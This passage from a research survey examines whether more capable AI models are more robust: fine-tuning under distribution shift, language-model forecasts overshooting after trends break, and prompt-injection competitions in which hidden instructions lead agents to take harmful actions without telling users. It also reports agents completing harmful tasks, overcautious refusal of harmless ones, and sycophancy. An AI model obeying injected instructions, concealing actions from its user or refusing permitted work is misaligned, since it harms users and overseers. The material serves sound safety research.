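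A reversed group also does not prove that the more accurate model has the higher worst-case risk. Suppose U contains only the two groups of images in the example of models A and B. A's worst-case error is then 60%, on the smaller group, and B's is 32%, on the larger one. B has the lower worst-case risk, even though it does worse than A on the larger group, which contains 77% of the images. If A had scored 70% on both groups, its worst-case error would have been 30%, slightly lower than B's. A reversal therefore raises worst-case risk only if it affects the group that is hardest for the more accurate model.

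Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, propose a measure between a single shifted average and the worst possible input. They take U to be all distributions whose entropy is within γ nats of the maximum, so that no test can concentrate on a few unusual inputs. If r is a model's error when every input in the domain is equally likely, one of their bounds is

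worst-case error ≤ (γ + ln 2) / (−ln r)

With γ = 0.5, a model with an average error r of 1% has a worst-case error of at most 26%. Reducing r tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers this limit only to 17%. The limit also requires r to be an average over all possible inputs, weighted equally, which an ordinary collection of photographs doesn't provide.

### What happens to one model during fine-tuning

Two models on a scatter plot may differ in design, size and training data, so it is hard to tell why one is more robust. Fine-tuning takes a model pretrained on a broad dataset and trains it further on a narrower task. This gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can follow the same model as its accuracy on the new task rises.

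An invented example shows how this can cause harm. A model predicts a number as a weighted sum of two features, and the right answer always equals the first feature, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After pretraining, the weights are 0.4 and 0. In the fine-tuning data, the second feature always equals the first, so it predicts the answer equally well. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends when they add up to 1, at 0.7 and 0.3. After a shift, the second feature becomes unrelated to the first and its variance rises to 4.

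| Model | Weights | Average squared error on the new task | Average squared error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.40 and 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning stopped early | 0.52 and 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average of the weights before and after | 0.55 and 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| True rule | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning at first reduces error both on the new task and after the shift, because the useful feature gains weight. Later, the growing weight on the shortcut adds more error after the shift than the useful feature removes, so the error after the shift rises above its original level while the error on the new task falls to zero.

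The retrained last layers on Camelyon17 are a real example of this, since their accuracy at the new hospital could fall while ordinary accuracy rose. Sanyal and colleagues also cite a proof by Kumar and colleagues that the two accuracies conflict when fine-tuning a certain kind of two-layer linear network.

Other results show a milder loss. According to Teney and colleagues, Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models rise above the usual line early in fine-tuning and return to it by the end. These models lose effective robustness, but they don't necessarily make more mistakes after the shift. For example, suppose a model goes from 80% ordinary and 76% shifted accuracy to 90% and 81.5%. Measured against the line with a slope of 0.7, it loses all 3.8 points of its effective robustness, yet it becomes more accurate under both conditions.

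In Miller and colleagues' experiments, models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better on both the ordinary and the shifted tests than models trained only on the task. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy, with the pretrained models further along it. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained models followed a different line, perhaps because they had learned from ImageNet to recognise animals from more angles. Pretraining can therefore improve robustness, even if some of that robustness is lost during fine-tuning.

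One remedy is to stop fine-tuning early. Another is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In the invented example, the averaged model keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new task and, unlike the fully fine-tuned model, has a lower error than the original after the shift. In a deep network, the average of two good sets of weights isn't guaranteed to be good, so a developer would have to test the averaged model.

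Loukas and colleagues offer a theorem in favour of gentle fine-tuning. For a learner that draws its model at random from a distribution, the worst-case error is at most the training error plus twice the distance between the distributions before and after fine-tuning. However, the theorem assumes that the starting distribution gives every possible answer equal probability for every input, so the learner starts out guessing. If it stays close to that starting distribution, its training error also stays close to that of guessing. With two possible answers, the theorem's upper limit is therefore never below 50%, so it cannot explain why gentle fine-tuning would keep a good model robust.

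The averaged model in the example is better than the original on both measures, so improving on the new task does not have to reduce robustness. It is still somewhat less accurate on the new task than the fully fine-tuned model, and every mixture of the two sets of weights involves a similar compromise near the end of training. But the true rule has no error under either condition. The model did not learn this rule because the fine-tuning data had no cases where the two features differed. A developer who added such cases could remove the conflict between accuracy on the new task and robustness.

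## Large errors of language models when trends break

The tests on image models count each answer as right or wrong, but errors in numerical forecasts also vary in size. A model can therefore do well on yes-or-no questions and still make the largest forecasting errors. Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in language models that forecast fast-growing quantities whose growth later broke off.

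### How the scoring rule changes the answer

The models in the study ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 114 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155. For each question, a model gave the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of its forecast. The 10% quantile is a number that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time.

The Brier score tests a forecast at one threshold. If a model gives probability p to the outcome exceeding the threshold, its score is (1 − p)² when that happens and p² when it doesn't, so lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, so it also depends on how far the forecast lies from the outcome.

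Twice the average loss over five quantiles approximates the CRPS. For an outcome y and the quantile q at level τ, the loss is τ × (y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

In a hypothetical example, a town has 1,000 cases of a disease, and two models forecast the number of cases three months later. The true number is 1,200.

| Quantile | Model A | Model B | Loss for A | Loss for B |
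|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| 25% | 800 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 75% | 1,200 | 5,000 | 0 | 950 |
| 90% | 1,400 | 12,000 | 20 | 1,080 |

Model A gives a 50% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and model B gives 75%. B has the better Brier score at that threshold, 0.06 against 0.25, but its CRPS is worse, at about 1,016, nine times A's 112. B also gives about a 23% chance of more than 6,000 cases. The Brier penalty at that threshold is only 0.05, but the CRPS adds up such penalties over thousands of thresholds.

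### Forecasts in a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the benchmark behind the main result. The benchmark uses 11 games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast the game's state 30 to 210 turns later. The numerical questions covered each civilization's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score.

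Merrill and colleagues compared the models' capability ranks with their forecasting ranks. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. The correlations mentioned earlier, +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, were based on CRPS. On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, the correlation based on Brier scores was +0.45.

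The two kinds of question differ in format, so the researchers also calculated Brier scores from the models' numerical forecasts. For the four quantities most prone to decline, higher capability correlated with better Brier performance (+0.50) but worse CRPS performance (−0.51) on the same forecasts.

Those four quantities were treasury, territory, population and number of cities, and their correlations were all negative at 210 turns. The correlations were positive for overall score and for technologies, which a civilization cannot lose in this game.

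The 330 numerical questions at each horizon came from the same 11 games, so they provide less evidence than 330 independent questions would. The 95% interval for the main result runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Among the four declining quantities, only treasury showed a clear negative correlation on its own (−0.46), and without treasury the combined correlation was −0.26, which could be due to chance. Near-duplicate models do not explain the main result, since the correlation strengthened to −0.68 when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release lines.

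### Why fast growth makes the errors large

To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially and then declined after a public-health intervention. The models received 60 days of unlabelled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and CRPS performance. On series that grew linearly before a sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61. An appendix describes this second result as null, but neither account shows more capable models doing worse on the linear series. Making the drop permanent did not produce a negative correlation.

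If growth continued for 100 days, a series that starts at 100 and doubles every ten days would reach 102,400, while one that starts at 100 and grows by ten a day would reach 1,100. If both instead fall back to 100 by then, a forecaster who extended the trend misses by 102,300 on the first series and by 1,000 on the second.

More capable models detected the exponential growth and extrapolated it further. In the game, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile barely changed. Capable models raised their high estimates but did not get better at estimating how far a quantity might fall.

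Merrill and colleagues conclude that the effect needs both fast growth and a break in the trend. Their linear series show that a break alone is not enough, but they did not test fast growth without a break. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model that follows the trend should do well if the trend continues.

### Model size and post-training

Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 or 405 billion parameters and with or without post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend. Each version continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series that grew in a straight line without a drop. At 210 steps, the median CRPS values were:

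| Version | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no post-training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, no post-training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either did alone. Post-training multiplied the error by more than ten in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 steps, post-training did not increase the error this much in either model.

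The larger post-trained model's average error was about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, even with the most extreme results trimmed, although the simulated populations had at most a million people. The models received only numbers, with no information about that limit. Anyone who knew the limit could have rejected the worst forecasts automatically.

This comparison varies size and post-training directly, so it is better causal evidence than the ranking of 28 models. But it covers only one model family, and it cannot show which of the several methods in Meta's post-training made the errors worse.

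### Epidemics, house prices and inflation

The pattern also appeared in real data, where the correlation on unlabelled series was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose all three because they knew the trend had broken, so these figures don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

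Measles gives a fairer test because the seasons were not selected by how sharply cases rose or fell. The data cover 1,339 state-seasons from 1928 to 1962, each being one state's measles season in one year. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.42 at 16 weeks.

A few models strongly influenced the measles result. Three Mistral models near the lower end of the capability range had average errors of about 390 to 420, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each averaged above 100,000. Without the Mistral models, the correlation at 16 weeks weakened to about −0.20, which is too small to distinguish from chance with so few models.

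Influenza did not show the reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for recent American data and +0.22 for historical epidemics. Neither was distinguishable from zero, and the historical test included only seven models. Merrill and colleagues attribute the difference to influenza's milder overshoot, with a median of only threefold even in the most explosive epidemics.

All of these models received only numbers, although people usually say what their data represent. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The models may have memorized how the pandemic went, which would not help with a new disease. For measles, however, telling the models only that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. That description identified neither the disease nor the year, so general knowledge seems to have helped.

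Naming the country and period did not improve the correlation for hyperinflation, although four models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers in a separate check. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its median estimates were roughly seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue also didn't remove the effect for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

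### Fewer surprises but larger misses

The study's title says that capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most", but this depends on which error matters. If a model's 90% quantiles are reliable, outcomes should exceed them 10% of the time. At the longest horizon in the game, outcomes for the four declining quantities exceeded them 39% of the time on average, and measles outcomes at 16 weeks exceeded them 79% of the time. The models usually set their high estimates too low, and more capable models came closer to the correct 10%.

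A hospital that plans its beds around the 90% quantile of a model's forecast might run out less often with a more capable model, but it might also occasionally prepare for an impossible number of patients. This resembles the view that capable systems fail less often but more harmfully, although here the harm depends on whether anyone acts on such a forecast.

Merrill and colleagues recalculated the Brier score on the measles data at nine thresholds, from a level that 10% of outcomes fell below to one that 90% fell below. More capable models did better at all nine. The large penalties behind the reversal in CRPS must therefore come mainly from thresholds higher than almost any real outcome.

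Capable models had no similar advantage when outcomes were unexpectedly low. Across the four declining quantities, capability made almost no difference to how often outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantiles. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes fell below those quantiles at the longest horizons, so a treasurer who relied on the estimates would often have run out of money.

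Results depend on the scale used to measure errors as well as on the scoring rule. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate Freeciv benchmark that scores treasury and population forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold error counts the same whether the true value is large or small. On that scale, model B in the invented example would do about 3.5 times worse than model A instead of nine times worse. The benchmark changes the game's rules and asks different questions, so it is not a replication. In its tests, most of the 11 models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but in the main setting nine of them estimated the effect's size so badly that predicting no effect would have scored better.

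No independent team appears to have repeated the study by Merrill and colleagues. Its warning about scoring rules is easier to check, because it follows from their definitions, and it applies to public claims about AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Merrill and both colleagues work, has announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the dispute, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute's main benchmark also scores only yes-or-no questions, so it would miss very large numerical errors.

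A break within a series is only one kind of distribution shift, and it may not involve unfamiliar data. The training data of language models presumably include accounts of many epidemics that peaked and many periods of inflation that ended. The study shows that the models can fail to use this information when they forecast. It does not measure their worst-case risk under other kinds of shift.

### Earlier cases of inverse scaling

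Inverse scaling trends, in which larger or more capable models do worse on a task, have reversed before. As Merrill and colleagues recount, McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models were more prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to some kinds of distraction. An example of distraction is a model that is told to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word but might write the familiar one. Wei and colleagues then found that performance on many such tasks was U-shaped, falling as models grew and rising again in still larger models.

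Those reversals suggest that a downward trend among existing models may not be permanent. Merrill and colleagues argue that their case is different because the most capable models performed worst and the cause was overcommitment to a real pattern, not distraction. Their results rule out a U shape only within the range they tested. Developers have since released more capable models, such as Claude Opus 5, which might forecast breaks better.

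### Inconsistent failures on long tasks

Most of the forecasting errors were in the same direction, since capable models set their upper quantiles too high after a trend broke. Other failures vary from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these two kinds of error becomes more common as tasks get longer and models get larger.

They split a model's error into two parts:

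error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ between attempts. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has a squared error of 16, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

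In one study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters answered each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. On every task, errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the study also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. This comparison does not quite isolate the effect of length, because some questions may have several wrong answers that a long argument can support but only one that a short argument can.

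Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so size improved their aim at the lowest point more than the steadiness of their path to it.

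Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as variance itself falls. For example, if a larger model reduces bias² from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4, total error falls from 32 to 5, but variance's share rises from 50% to 80%. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures this share, so it cannot show that more capable models are more erratic overall.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, similarly argues that a model that makes hardly any errors could still have high error-incoherence, which would be little evidence of whether it could competently pursue a harmful goal. The post also argues that larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked skill, which is different from having the wrong goal.

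One of the researchers replied that the measure covers only how consistent errors are across attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of task length their most robust finding. They still take the results as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue.

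That reading has an exception when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear correct answers, so training for the right answer was the same as training for the intended goal. When the reward is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had this kind of consistent fault.

The difference between random and systematic errors matters for worst-case risk, even though these experiments did not involve distribution shift. If a model fails at random on 1% of attempts, whatever the input, its failure rate stays at 1% when some inputs become more common. A second model could have the same failure rate on the training distribution because it always fails on one input that makes up 1% of that distribution. Its failure rate would rise to 100% if that input became the only one. If 1,000 copies of the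 second model received that input at the same time, they would all fail together, while failures among copies of the first model would be scattered.

Random failures can still be severe when a task has many irreversible steps, because small chances of error accumulate. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging up to 32 attempts reduces variance, but averaging does not remove bias. If a model consistently follows exponential growth too far, the average of its forecasts would still overshoot. Averaging is also impractical for a model acting in the world, which may get only one attempt.

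## Capability and resistance to adversarial inputs

A model's systematic failures are most dangerous when someone is looking for them. An attacker who finds one input on which a model reliably fails can use it repeatedly, however well the model does on other inputs. If capability makes models more robust, more capable models should be harder to attack this way.

### Two public competitions

Some of the largest tests concern AI agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, hoping it will obey them instead of its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people tried this on 13 frontier models in 41 simulated scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took a particular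 harmful action and gave its user no sign of it.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These scores had a correlation of −0.31 with the attack success rate, so attacks on more capable models succeeded somewhat less often. With only 13 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size (p = 0.30). The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so higher capability might make models much more resistant to attack or slightly less resistant. The scores also may not match the versions of the models that people attacked, because the scores came from other sources and the organisers ran all but three of the models without extended reasoning.

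*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition by the same organiser, Gray Swan AI. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. More capable models again tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but there were many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't proportionally more robust.

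Participants in both competitions chose how much effort to put into each model. In 2026, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. But most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the organisers hid the models' names, so uneven effort is less likely to explain the ranking. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 may have looked weaker than it was because it was added late, after participants had had time to practise.

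### Success rates and the worst case

These success rates are averages over the attacks people happened to try. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked is a closer measure of worst-case risk. In the 2026 competition, that share was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 (13 of 37 scenarios) and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 2025 competition, every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers tested.

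More attempts can only raise this share, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, compared with 12,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success after 200 tries, and an attacker with an 8.5% success rate would have about the same chance after 11. Attacking the more robust model therefore takes more time and resources, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

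Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the participants, who could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any separate filters, so the results apply to the models rather than the products built on them.

### Trends within one developer's models

The relationship with capability looks clearer within a single model family. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

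*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) found that more capable models in OpenAI's GPT family generally resisted automated attacks better, though its test sets were small. Of 21 scenarios from the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded in 13 against GPT-5.1 and in 17 against the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In 30 cases from another benchmark, GPT-5.1 did no better than the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

A trend within each family can nearly disappear when someone pools the families, because developers differ in how well they train their models to resist attack. In an invented example, two developers each release three models:

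| Capability score | Attack success rate, developer A | Attack success rate, developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | 8% |
| 70 | 2% | 7% |
| 80 | 1% | 6% |

The correlation between capability and attack success is −1 within each family but only −0.31 across all six models, the same as in the competition, because the five-point difference between the developers obscures most of the trend. The real data have a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, a difference of 3.7 points, compared with 0.8 points across the three Claude models.

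Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. This fits the data, but they did not measure how much effort each developer put into safety. Safety effort also doesn't guarantee robustness. Meta's SecAlign 70B, which was specially trained to resist hidden instructions, belonged to a group of openly available models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

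A trend within a family doesn't isolate the effect of capability either. A developer may give its best model more safety training, or release it later with better methods. Among the Claude models, Haiku also used extended reasoning, while the other two did not.

### Fixed test sets age

Dziemian and colleagues also selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A developer who tested Opus only on the Qwen attacks would have measured a success rate of zero, although people had already found other attacks that worked.

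This makes it harder to measure progress with old attacks. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the selected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because 344 of the attacks came from people who had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again, leaving them out would lower the older model's figure only to about 37%. The newer model therefore probably resisted these attacks better, but nobody had yet spent three weeks looking for attacks that worked on it.

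### Two Qwen3 models of similar capability

The competitions tested agents against outsiders, but an agent's own user may also ask it to do harm. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave agents 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment. The harmful tasks varied in length and in how well they disguised their purpose. The results included:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Average share of harmful steps carried out |
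|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 1.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 19.0% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 15.0% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 8.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 10.0% | 13% |

Ma and colleagues rate the two largest Qwen3 models, which have the same number of parameters, as the most capable in the study, but they do not explain how they measured capability. The Instruct version refused almost three times as many harmful tasks as the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that training for complex planning may have weakened the Thinking version's safety training, but they did not test this.

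Within a model family, the more capable model was not always safer here either. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini were about equally safe, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer harmful tasks than the smaller Flash. Part of Flash's advantage may be indiscriminate caution, since it also refused 15% of the harmless tasks. Weak agents can also look safe because they lack ability. Ma and colleagues found that some models refused more of the longest tasks, apparently because they could not plan them.

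When the researchers told the agent which tool to use at each step, the Thinking version's refusal rate rose from 27% to 70%. Ma and colleagues infer that planning distracts a model from judging whether a task is harmful. Seeing the right tools may also have made the purpose of a disguised task more obvious.

One study calls capability a "magnifier" of risk, because a capable agent can carry out a complex harmful plan that it fails to refuse. The Qwen3 results give this only limited support. Assuming refused tasks contributed almost no harm, both large models and the much smaller Qwen3-32B completed about 95% of the harmful steps in the tasks they did not refuse. In this study, the harm depended on how often a Qwen3 model refused, and its skill made little difference. The models might differ more on harder tasks.

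### Size, reasoning and adversarial training

Changing one ingredient of capability at a time gives a cleaner test of its effect. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarises earlier studies that did this. For image models, more unlabelled training data and deeper or wider networks all improved robustness. For language models, one study found that larger models resisted an attack somewhat better, but another found problems that worsened with size. The paper concludes that these earlier studies don't settle whether size helps or hurts robustness overall.

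It also warns against drawing conclusions from tests with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose a larger model halves an attacker's success rate per attempt, from 2% to 1%. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 87% to 63%, but 200 attempts bring it back to 87%. Whether defenders gain from larger models therefore depends on how easily attackers can increase their own efforts.

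Results on longer reasoning are similarly mixed. The same paper cites a study by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that longer reasoning can reliably improve robustness. In the 2026 competition's follow-up test, Kimi K2 failed on 30% of the selected attacks with reasoning and 35% without. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, while giving o3-mini more time to reason made almost no difference.

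Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that scale and adversarial training together can improve both accuracy and robustness. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attack, had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues in 2018 had 79.6% and 41.9%. The two tests used different attacks, but the newer model's lead on both measures is probably too large for that to explain it.

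The improvement needed a large network and 300 million additional synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading model, concluded that scale alone does not fully solve the problem, at least for images. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the best model in the ranking was 75.22% accurate on unmodified images but only 42.66% accurate under attack.

Fixed tests can mislead here as well. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% on the standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% when someone tried other attacks. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to run such extra tests, so that developers cannot do well merely by preparing for the standard ones.

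### Lowering worst-case risk directly

A more direct way to test whether a model must lose performance to become robust is to train it to fail less badly in the worst case, then measure how well it still does its main job. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* does this, although its main aim is to improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which predict rare failures from a small test.

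The method works as follows:

1. The researchers repeatedly split the training tasks at random into a small set, which stands for tests before release, and a large one, which stands for real use.
2. They use the highest risk scores in the small set to forecast the highest in the large set. A risk score measures how close the model comes to failing on a task.
3. Training changes the model so that this forecast becomes more accurate, but ignores any adjustment to a score that would raise it.
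4. A further term in the training objective protects the model's main job.

The restriction in step 3 matters because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one trial without the restriction, the forecast error fell sharply, but the highest probability of failure on new tasks rose from about 11% to over 50%.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually had none, while 1,920 layouts in simulated use had about three. The researchers compared their method with further training that simply maximised reward:

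| | Training for better forecasts | Training for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward on the original tasks | Rose 27% | Rose 18% |
| Worst regret on new layouts | Fell to 1/3.5 | Fell to 1/2.6 |
| Squared forecast error | Fell to 1/14 | Fell to 1/15 |

Both methods improved ordinary and worst-case performance, so the original agent must not have reached the point where improving one requires worsening the other. Better agents might still face that trade-off.

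In the other main experiment, a 600-million-parameter language model had to keep a password secret. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually missed them. Training for better forecasts reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training that directly minimised risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

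The effect on the model's main task is harder to judge. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how much its predictions on ordinary prompts changed. Their method changed predictions for the first word or word fragment over 100 times less than direct risk minimisation did, but that text only begins the model's reasoning. At the start of a reply, with reasoning switched off, the difference was only about a factor of two. A small change in predictions also suggests, but does not prove, that the model remains equally useful.

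A model could also lower its risk score by leaking the password later in its reply, since the score covered only the start. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

At first, the method worked less well on real prompts labeled as toxic. Early training runs ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. In the password experiment, the gentler version lowered the highest probability of a leak by an average of 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 for the original method.

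The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. Before training, forecasts for the toxic prompts underestimated the worst case in all 11 models checked, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The underestimation showed no trend with model size.

The method can handle a distribution shift if developers have examples of it. When the simulated tests used only the mildest prompts and simulated use contained the others, training improved the forecast about as much as without a shift. But the researchers did not test shifts for which they had no training examples. They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, yet their highest risk scores can differ by any amount once the number of uses is large enough. A small measured shift therefore does not guarantee that the worst failures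 will be as mild as in training.
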